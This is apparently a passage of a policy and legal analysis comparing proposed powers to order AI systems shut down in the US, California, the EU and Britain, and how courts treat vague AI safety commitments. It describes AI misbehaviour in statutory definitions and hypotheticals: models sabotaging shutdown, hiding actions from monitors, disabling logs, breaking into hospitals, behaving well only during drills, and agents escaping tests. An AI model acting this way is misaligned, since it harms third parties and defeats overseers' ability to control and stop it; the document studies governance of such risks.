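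| Threshold | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage for unintended harm; no figure for other incidents | More than 50 people killed or severely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not given | Not given |
| Standard of proof | None | Not given | "Compelling evidence" | Not given |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials, if the company fails or refuses to act | Not given |
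| Court review | Afterwards, on a petition filed within 60 days | Before any suspension | Afterwards, with the order already in force | "Due process", without details |
| Duration | No limit | Not given | Until the imminent danger has passed | Not given |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Not given | Not given | Civil penalties, without amounts |
| Required drills | None | Not given | Regular independent tests | Not given |

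The Kill Switch Act has the most complete text and is the furthest along, but it has not left the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't, someone will have to introduce it again. Lieu's election in November to the fourth-highest post among House Democrats should help him if that happens. The AEGIS Act is only "an early, private draft", according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). California's recommendations need legislation, and lawmakers there return on 7 December. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still collecting comments and have not published a bill.

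A fifth proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an "emergency order" to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte. Crowell & Moring also describe another proposal called the SAFE AI Act, by Senator Mark Warner, which instead concerns testing and verifying models.

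Any of the federal bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September he argued that existing powers were adequate, and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took this as a sign that he wouldn't sign new rules. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member votes, an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

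### Must the harm have happened already?

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds: a model sabotages an instruction to shut it down; it hides a capability, an intention or an action from the system monitoring it; it does something its developer or operator didn't intend and causes ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage; or there is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

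Only incidents involving deaths or economic damage have to meet a threshold. Suppose an airline's AI booking agent starts cancelling passengers' tickets to improve the airline's punctuality figures. Nobody is hurt and the airline loses $50,000, but nobody intended the agent to pursue that goal, so the Secretary could call it a loss of control. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That limits what the Secretary may do, but a Secretary who wanted to intervene could usually find a reason easily.

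The bill's trigger also misses models that help people make biological weapons, which most companies' safety frameworks treat as one of the most serious dangers. If an evaluator found that a released model gave terrorists working instructions for such a weapon, that alone wouldn't be a covered incident, because the model would be doing what its users asked and nobody would yet have died. Unless the model had also hidden something or resisted a shutdown, the Secretary could warn the company but couldn't order it to withdraw the model.

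Anthropic's draft does cover that case, because the danger only has to be foreseeable and imminent. But its threshold is much higher, and published accounts give a figure for the size of the harm but none for its probability. A model with a 90 percent chance of killing 40 people would fall below the threshold, assuming no other severe injuries, even though it would cause 36 deaths on average. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 would cause ten deaths on average, but it could count if a judge accepted that such a remote danger was "imminent".

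Business Today points out that none of the recent incidents involving AI agents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The draft could still have been useful, since a judge would have to consider what an agent was about to do. But the incidents suggest that officials would often be arguing from a forecast, with much of the evidence produced by the company.

The longer officials want to stop a model for, the surer they should be that the stop will prevent a disaster. Suppose a shutdown costs a developer and its customers $100 million a day, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $10 billion. A two-day stop costs $200 million, so it is worth ordering if the chance that it will prevent the disaster is above 2 percent. A ninety-day stop costs $9 billion, so it is worth ordering only if that chance is above 90 percent.

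California's requirement for "compelling evidence" therefore makes more sense for a long shutdown than for the first two days, when officials know least. The Kill Switch Act sets no standard of proof for either period. A court reviewing an order would probably apply the general test in American administrative law and decide whether the official acted arbitrarily or had a reasonable basis in the evidence.

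Officials also have to hear about a danger in time. The Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The Secretary can demand documents and testimony sooner, but only after learning of a possible problem from someone else. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, but they would assess companies only periodically and might miss a danger that arose between assessments. California's report recommends that companies report serious incidents within 48 hours and imminent catastrophic risks within 24.

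The federal proposals could weaken California's. Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Neither list of overridden rules includes shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the reports and audits it would use to decide when to do so. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors and Trahan say they would let states keep stronger protections.

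### A secretary's order or a judge's

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, during which the order would stay in force. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail.

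Under that default, the model stays off if an official is slow to act. Anthropic's draft leaves the model on until a judge orders otherwise, so the company can keep running it while the Commerce Department hesitates or its lawyers prepare the case. Involving a court needn't cause a long delay, because a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours when the evidence is clear. But the department would first have to turn test results into evidence that persuades a judge who may never have seen an AI evaluation.

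California's report recommends that an official's order take effect at once, and that the developer be able to ask a court to block it temporarily. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

The Kill Switch Act has no comparable way of ending an order. A company can ask for reconsideration in the first 48 hours and go to court in the first 60 days. If it needs 70 days to repair its model, it can show the Secretary the repair, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to look at it and gives the company no right to have the order lifted. The Secretary must report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

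Parts of the Kill Switch Act also depend on rules that officials would write later. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue orders from the first day, because the bill defines which companies and systems it covers. But companies would have no duty to be able to shut down their systems until the department made a rule requiring it, which it would have 90 days to do. If the department missed that deadline, as the regulators who implemented Dodd-Frank often did, the Secretary could order a company to shut down a system before any rule required the company to be able to do so. Voluntary standards explaining how to shut a system down would come after 180 days.

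The definitions might not cover the newest models. To be covered, a system must have used computing power worth more than $100 million, and the company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means an individual system, a model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the bill might not cover its developer for that model. The bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions every year, and the Secretary could correct this then, but a later Secretary could also use the updates to exempt more companies.

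For a company that barely qualifies, the maximum fine of $20 million a day would be almost fifteen times its average daily revenue from the system. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the fine would be only about 15 percent of a day's revenue, and the company might prefer to pay while it argued its case. The Secretary would also have to give the company a hearing before imposing the fine. The government's stronger option is to seek a court order, because a company that defies one can face further penalties for contempt.

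### The power that the European Commission already has

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026. A case can begin when a panel of independent scientists sends the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. After consulting a board of national representatives, the office can test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. The testing can include access to the model and its source code.

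The Commission may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Otherwise it can request that the developer take safety measures or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the American bill's maximum rate.

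Developers normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear them afterwards. They can also challenge its decision in the EU's courts.

The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can request measures to reduce a systemic risk. The Act does not require such a concern for withdrawing a model. It sets only a general requirement that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires the Commission to act proportionately, so it would struggle to justify withdrawing a model over a trivial fault. Even so, withdrawal is the strongest measure and its trigger is the least precise, so the first developer to face it will probably ask a court to interpret the wording.

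The Commission's procedure suits a danger that builds up over weeks, such as a model whose safeguards keep failing, but it is less useful in the first hours of an attack. It also applies to the EU market, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that a company is still testing on its own servers in California.

### Britain has started to plan

Britain's government had not proposed an equivalent power by October 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister for AI said the government was "taking the first steps" towards a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026). The plan would help officials establish what had gone wrong, contain it and support those affected. The minister didn't say which official could order a company to turn an agent off.

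The most likely place for such a power is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would let ministers direct the organisations it regulates, including large data centres, to deal with cyber threats to national security. A direction might therefore cover an AI agent running in one of those data centres, but the bill doesn't regulate AI developers as such.

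Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could better protect against loss of control and cyberattacks by AI. His examples were identifying and reporting near misses, reducing risks that spread across organisations, and learning from incidents. These measures would give a future decision-maker better evidence, but they wouldn't give anyone the power to order a system stopped. The government promised to consider proposals while the bill went through Parliament but didn't commit to any. If it adds such a power to the bill and leaves the trigger to secondary legislation, the power will have the same weakness as the one over chatbots.

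### One rogue agent under three texts

Suppose a company earned $2 billion last year from an AI agent that manages its customers' computer networks. On Monday a customer discovers that the agent has turned off part of the log of its actions and rented extra servers with the customer's money. By Tuesday it has used stolen passwords to break into the systems of forty other organisations, including three hospitals. The losses come to $3 million, and nobody has been hurt. On Wednesday the company releases a fix and says the problem is under control. An outside evaluator disagrees and estimates a 10 percent chance that the agent will disable hospital equipment and kill more than fifty people within a week.

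The Secretary of Homeland Security could act under the Kill Switch Act on Monday because the agent has hidden its actions from a monitoring system. Nobody has to prove that deaths are likely. The company might reply that a software fault interrupted the log and that the agent rented servers in a clumsy attempt to do its job, but the agent would already be restricted by then. The Secretary might not know about any of this on Monday, though, because the company's report isn't due for another two weeks.

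Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably have to wait. The draft covers cyberattacks, but $3 million is far below the $1 billion threshold, and nobody predicts mass casualties until Wednesday. The evaluator then has until Saturday to report to the Commerce Department, which has to go to a judge. The company's lawyers could argue that an event with a 10 percent chance of happening isn't imminent, and the government would answer that nobody should take that risk with three hospitals. The published descriptions of the draft don't settle which side would win.

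California's officials would have reason to worry on Tuesday, because an agent that breaks into hospitals against its developer's wishes creates a serious risk of losing control. But CalMatters reports that the state's power would apply when companies refuse to contain their systems, and this company is working on a fix. The dispute on Wednesday would be whether a fix that may not work counts as taking action. If officials decided that the fix didn't count and that the evaluator's evidence was compelling, they could stop the agent that day and defend the decision in court afterwards.

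Now suppose the agent was an unreleased model that got out while the company was testing its hacking skills. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". July's break-in at Hugging Face began in such a test, and Anadolu Agency concluded that it wouldn't necessarily have activated the law it inspired. One could argue that the red-teaming exclusion no longer applies, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and an agent inside a hospital's network has left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it covers a company only if the company makes the technology available to others, which the developer of an unreleased model hasn't done. A court might well decide that the Secretary had no power over the model.

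California's recommendations would come closer to covering the unreleased model, because companies would need procedures for stopping training as well as for disabling agents.

### Who would turn it off?

An order to stop an AI system is useful only if someone can carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examines whether American authorities could stop an AI system by cutting off its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. It also finds that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it.

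Colgan and colleagues treat cutting the power as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and the least precise.

| Step | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
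| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to cut it off | Network and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough to keep it online |
| Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup generators start, or the system moves to computers abroad |

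Backup power is meant to keep a data centre running through a power cut, and it did so in two recent cases that the study cites. Finding the right building is also difficult, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one, so a model trained at one enormous site can run at many smaller ones.

The study's main example is an agent that a mid-sized firm builds for commercial cyber operations by adapting a frontier model it has licensed. The firm runs the agent in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer can't turn the agent off, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version or the hardware.

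The Kill Switch Act wouldn't help much in this example. The mid-sized firm probably earns less than $500 million from the agent, so the bill wouldn't cover it. The original developer is large enough to be covered, but it can't stop the agent. The Secretary could order the developer to shut down its own service, but that would cut off its other customers and leave the agent running. To stop the agent, officials would have to persuade the firm or the data centre, or go to court, which the study describes as the realistic route when private companies won't cooperate.

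The criticism that proposals neglect how a stop order would be carried out is less fair where a large developer runs its own model. The Kill Switch Act would require such a developer to be able to stop the model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. After an order, officials would have to verify compliance through audits, technical data or inspections. But the bill doesn't require the company to practise using these controls, so the first full test might take place in an emergency.

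California's report goes further. Companies would prepare procedures with their cloud providers, and independent specialists would regularly check that a model couldn't resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. An earlier state bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. A 2025 version of its successor, SB 53, only required developers to disclose whether they had that ability, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

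A drill could still give false confidence. A model that recognises tests may shut down when told to during a drill, and in a real emergency it may have accounts and copies that the drill didn't include. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could also cause several failures at once, for instance by deceiving the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

Cutting the power would be most useful when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can find. According to the study, it probably won't work if an agent can move to new computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. California's report also says that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. These limits are a reason to act early and to include data centres in the plans. The power to order a shutdown would still have some use, because many systems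 will depend on servers that their developers control.

### Would governments misuse the power?

A president's appointee could use a safety emergency to punish a company the president dislikes. Anthropic's experience in 2026 makes that fear understandable. The Trump administration banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* lists that ban together with the forced suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* is one of several objections to the government's treatment of the company. The June restrictions may have had a sound security reason, but the Kill Switch Act's trigger is broad enough to also allow orders made for bad reasons.

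Supporters of a new law can reply that these things happened without one. An official who needs a listed incident to act, must report to Congress and may lose in court is more constrained than one who can adapt an export rule. This argument works only if the new power replaces the older ones. The Kill Switch Act would leave them in place and so give a hostile administration one more tool. Anthropic's draft would forbid every other federal agency and officer from independently halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause, which might have ruled out what happened in June.

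The same clause could do harm in a real emergency, because no other agency could step in if the Commerce Department were slow or mistaken. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Commerce Secretary could act without asking a judge first.

A mistaken shutdown can also hurt people. A hospital that uses a model to schedule operations needs a backup if the model is shut down. The Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the shutdown rule. They must also consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or returning customers to an earlier version, but they don't have to require any of these measures. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure would give a hospital more protection if the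 company had kept an earlier version ready.

Companies might also avoid looking for problems if finding one could lead to a shutdown. To discourage this, the Kill Switch Act keeps their reports confidential and treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for a smaller fine. But confidentiality would also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the Secretary had ignored a serious warning.

The Secretary might well not act on evidence that an AI system is dangerous. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, even after a hundred deaths. European governments could also choose whether to grant refugees temporary protection, and they declined to do so for two decades. Officials have a reason to hesitate, because shutting down a popular model will anger customers the same day, and nobody will see the disaster that a successful shutdown prevented.

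Some critics want the law to act before a dangerous model exists. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him dismissing slower development as insufficient. Amodei's November proposals fall between a ban and an emergency order. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that independent tests found unsafe, though someone would still have to decide what counts as unsafe. Officials and companies would then argue over the evidence at a calmer time, before hospitals depended on the model or it had a chance to copy itself.

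## Can a court or regulator enforce a commitment with missing details?

If the missing details are never written, people who relied on the commitment can sometimes sue. Judges seldom write the details themselves, and what they do instead depends on the commitment's legal form.

### Contracts and the "agreement to agree"

Lawyers call a contract that leaves an essential term for later negotiation an "agreement to agree", and courts usually refuse to enforce it. In *Walford v Miles* (House of Lords, 1992), the owners of a photographic processing business were negotiating to sell it to the Walfords for £2 million. They promised to stop dealing with anyone else if the Walfords produced a letter from their bank confirming it would lend the money. The bank sent the letter, but the owners sold to another buyer.

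In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords held that a promise to go on negotiating in good faith was too uncertain to enforce. Each side in a negotiation may pursue its own interests and walk away, so a court can't easily tell a proper withdrawal from an improper one. The sellers' promise not to deal with other buyers might have been enforceable by itself if it had had an end date. The Walfords got £700 for misrepresentation but nothing for the broken promises. The following year, in *Pitt v PHH Asset Management*, the Court of Appeal enforced a similar promise not to deal with others, which lasted for a fixed fourteen days.

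In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), New York's highest court refused to set a missing rent because the lease gave no method for calculating one. The lease let a shop's tenant renew for five years at a rent "to be agreed upon". The landlord asked for $900 a month, while the tenant's appraiser put the fair rent at about $545. The judges said a formula or a clause sending the question to an arbitrator would have been enough.

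Courts do fill gaps when the parties clearly meant to be bound and some outside measure exists. If two American companies agree on a sale of wheat without setting a price, a judge can use the wheat market to set a reasonable one. There is no such market for judging how dangerous an AI model may be. So if a developer promised an investor to pause "at a risk level to be agreed", a court would probably refuse to enforce the promise, as with the delicatessen's rent. A court would be much more likely to enforce a promise to pause "at the level our named evaluator sets".

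Some American courts are more willing than English ones to enforce a promise to negotiate. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), Delaware's Supreme Court enforced an express promise to negotiate a drug licence in good faith, and allowed damages for the loss of the deal the companies would otherwise have made. But the companies had already drawn up a term sheet, so the judges could compare SIGA's later demands with it.

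### The AGI clause

For several years, one of the AI industry's most valuable contracts depended on a trigger that nobody knew how to measure. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and got commercial rights only to the technology OpenAI built before it reached AGI. This limit was partly a safeguard to keep the most powerful systems under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit board rather than a commercial partner. The board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

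Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter wasn't concrete enough for a contract with Microsoft. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a different definition in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

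A court could have worked with that figure, although the test was whether the systems had the "ability" to earn the money. If OpenAI's experts forecast profits of $110 billion and Microsoft's forecast $60 billion, a judge would have had to choose between two guesses about future sales. The clause was still probably not an agreement to agree. The contract already had a definition and a procedure, which the companies said in February 2026 had not changed, and the clause could apparently operate without any further deal. Outsiders can't be sure, because the companies didn't publish the contract.

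In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The new terms also reduced how much depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and an amendment in April 2026 removed the AGI trigger.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
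| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The New York judges would have accepted an outside decision-maker like this panel to set the delicatessen's rent. But the announcement didn't specify who would choose the panel's members, or what would happen if OpenAI never made a declaration for them to verify. Verification would end OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration.

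OpenAI (2026) describes the payments under the April amendment as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) notes that the panel is gone and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. A judge can enforce a fixed date without deciding what AGI is, but a fixed date doesn't prevent a commercial partner from obtaining a very powerful system.

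Doubts about the definition may not have caused the change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which draws on The Information, the companies reopened the contract because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service.

### When does a broken pledge count as deception?

A public pledge usually isn't a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return for it. In the United States, a regulator may still act, because federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

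A company that breaks a promise hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, because it may have meant the promise when it made it and changed its mind later. The case against the company is stronger if it never intended to keep the promise. Leaving the promise on its website after it has stopped keeping it also strengthens the case, because customers will read it as a description of what the company does now.

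Vague wording makes either kind of deception hard to prove. In 2014 the FTC accused Snapchat of telling users that their messages would disappear, when recipients had several easy ways to keep them. Anyone could test that claim, but in 2019 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by investors in the insurer Cigna over its statements that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law. The judges thought the statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

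The Cigna case concerned securities, but there is a similar distinction in consumer law, where empty praise is called "puffery". "We test our models responsibly" is close to puffery, while "We never connect a model to the internet during a cyber test" is a claim that someone could disprove with one log file.

Joint pledges such as the Seoul commitments and the White House accord pose a further problem for the FTC because companies made them to governments. The FTC generally presumes that a company's express claims are material, but the claims still have to reach consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed one of these pledges. The FTC would have a better case if the company had repeated the promise in its advertising.

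The penalty may also come late, because a first offence of this kind usually leads to an order to stop, and the company risks a fine if it then breaks the order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

### What the FTC and California allege

On 30 September the FTC confirmed an investigation into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it concerns unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. The FTC has made no public allegation against a particular AI company over the summer's break-ins. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

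Two weeks later the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials. Officials may want the marketing materials to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

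California went further when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and its provision letting public authorities sue to end a public nuisance.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. He claims the company instead removed safeguards for those tests and, for weeks, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

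OpenAI has not accepted this account of its conduct. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesman said that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

The claim about constant oversight seems the easiest part of the case to decide. A judge can learn from OpenAI's logs and staff whether anyone was watching, without having to settle how dangerous a model may be. Bonta also doesn't have to find a customer who relied on the statement, because California law lets the state sue over statements likely to deceive the public.

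To win the nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on a promise, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably interferes with the safety of a considerable number of people. If he succeeds, the judge may have to decide how isolated a test environment must be and how closely staff must watch it. California's courts have handled a technical nuisance case before, when local governments sued paint makers over lead in old houses, but that case lasted from 2000 until a $305 million settlement in 2019.

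Penalties for unfair or fraudulent practices run up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what the judge counts as a violation. Eighty incidents would bring at most $200,000, while a misleading statement to each of a million customers could bring $2.5 billion. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to.

Other states have sued OpenAI over harm to its users, a kind of harm that fits consumer law better than harm to Hugging Face, a target of the attack. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured people that ChatGPT was safe while disregarding experts' warnings.

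### Does California's SB 53 reward vague frameworks?

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and the attorney general can enforce it without showing that a broken promise misled anyone. Since January 2026 the attorney general has been able to seek up to $1 million for each violation. Regulatory Oversight (2025) describes this penalty for reporting and disclosure failures, and the statute sets the same maximum for a developer that breaks its own framework.

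A specific promise is better than a vague one, but it also makes the company easier to punish. Suppose a developer promises to withdraw a failed model within 48 hours and takes five days. To prove a breach, the attorney general needs only the dates when the evaluator made its final finding and when customers lost access. If a rival promised to "respond promptly and appropriately" and also took five days, the state would have to prove that five days wasn't prompt.

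OpenAI has already faced a dispute over the wording of its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyber capability, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said the wording had been unclear. No penalty appears to have followed.

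Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that SB 53 makes enforceable. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the company broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, the attorney general couldn't simply claim that it had broken its SB 53 framework.

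SB 53 limits how vague a framework can be. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk and uses outside evaluators. A developer that left out one of these subjects could face a penalty even if it had broken no promise, but it could cover all of them without giving a figure. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so Anthropic couldn't freely mislead people about its voluntary policy.

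The incentive to write vaguely may also be small, because the penalty is small. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. A developer deciding how precisely to write is probably more worried about customers, lawsuits and the cost of a pause than about this penalty. Raising the penalty without requiring more precise frameworks would strengthen the objection.

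The law also lets developers change their frameworks without the state's approval, as long as they publish and explain any material change within 30 days. A company that expects to miss its 48-hour deadline can avoid a penalty by changing the deadline before the model fails.

Bonta's suit may not test any of this. He alleges that OpenAI ignored internal policies, but the front page of his complaint doesn't cite SB 53. The SB 53 framework covers catastrophic risk, which CalMatters describes as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no harm on that scale. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the ban on unlawful business practices can cover breaches of other statutes.

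### How to sue an agency that never writes the rule

American federal courts can compel an agency to take action that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court strictly limited this power in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). An environmental group had sued to make a federal agency protect land from off-road vehicles. Congress had told the agency to keep the land suitable for preservation as wilderness, but left it to decide how. The Court rejected the claim because judges can order only a specific action that the law requires.

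| Wording of an AI statute | Could a court order the agency to set a threshold? |
|---|---|
| "The Secretary may set a threshold" | No, because the Secretary has a choice |
| "The Secretary shall ensure that AI models are safe" | Probably not, because no specific action is required |
| "The Secretary shall set a threshold by 1 June 2027" | Yes, if the Secretary misses the date |

Even when an agency has a clear duty to write a rule, judges often give it more time. In *TRAC v. FCC* (1984), a federal appeals court listed the factors judges should weigh. A timetable set by Congress counts against the agency, and delay is harder to excuse when lives are at risk than when only money is. Judges also consider who is harmed by the wait and what other work the agency would have to put aside. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding that officials acted in bad faith. A late rule on biological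 weapons would be a strong case for a court order, but an agency with ten other urgent rules to write could still ask for more time.

In one case over the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, the plaintiff won but went years without a lasting rule. Congress had told the Securities and Exchange Commission to write a rule by April 2011 making oil and mining companies disclose payments to governments. A court struck down the agency's first version in 2013, and the agency was slow to replace it. The charity Oxfam America sued, and in 2015 a judge ordered the agency to produce an expedited schedule. The agency finished the rule in June 2016, but Congress and President Trump cancelled it in February 2017. The agency issued a new version in December 2020.

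Oxfam could show that it lacked information the law entitled it to, but a plaintiff who wants an AI threshold set may struggle to show any injury before an accident happens.

British ministers have more freedom to delay. In the *Fire Brigades Union* case of 1995, the House of Lords held that a minister had no enforceable duty to bring part of an Act into force on a particular date. He did have to keep the question under review, and he couldn't defeat Parliament's plan by setting up an incompatible scheme of his own. A campaigner would have had difficulty getting a court to order the government to start the Digital Economy Act's age checks in 2019.

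### Sweden takes the European Commission to court

EU law allows an "action for failure to act" against an EU institution. The complainant first calls on the institution to act. If the institution hasn't defined its position within two months, the complainant has two more months to sue. Governments can use this procedure freely, but a company or campaign group normally has to show that the missing act would concern it directly and individually.

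Sweden took the European Commission to court over chemicals that disrupt human hormones. In 2012 the EU adopted a regulation on biocides, products such as disinfectants and insect sprays, that restricted those with hormone-disrupting ingredients. The regulation gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying these ingredients. The Commission missed the deadline, saying that its draft had met scientific criticism and that it wanted to study the economic effects of different options.

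Sweden sued in July 2014, and the European Parliament, the Council and several governments supported it. On 16 December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken a clear and unconditional duty. The regulation didn't require a study of the economic effects, and the judges held that such a study could not excuse a missed deadline. The regulation's provisional criteria, which applied until the Commission finished its work, didn't excuse the delay either.

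The Commission finished its study and adopted the biocide criteria on 4 September 2017, almost 21 months after the judgment. The criteria applied from June 2018, nearly four and a half years after the original deadline. The court could declare that the Commission had failed to act, which obliged the Commission to comply, but the judges couldn't write the criteria or fine the Commission in that case. The criteria might have taken even longer without the suit.

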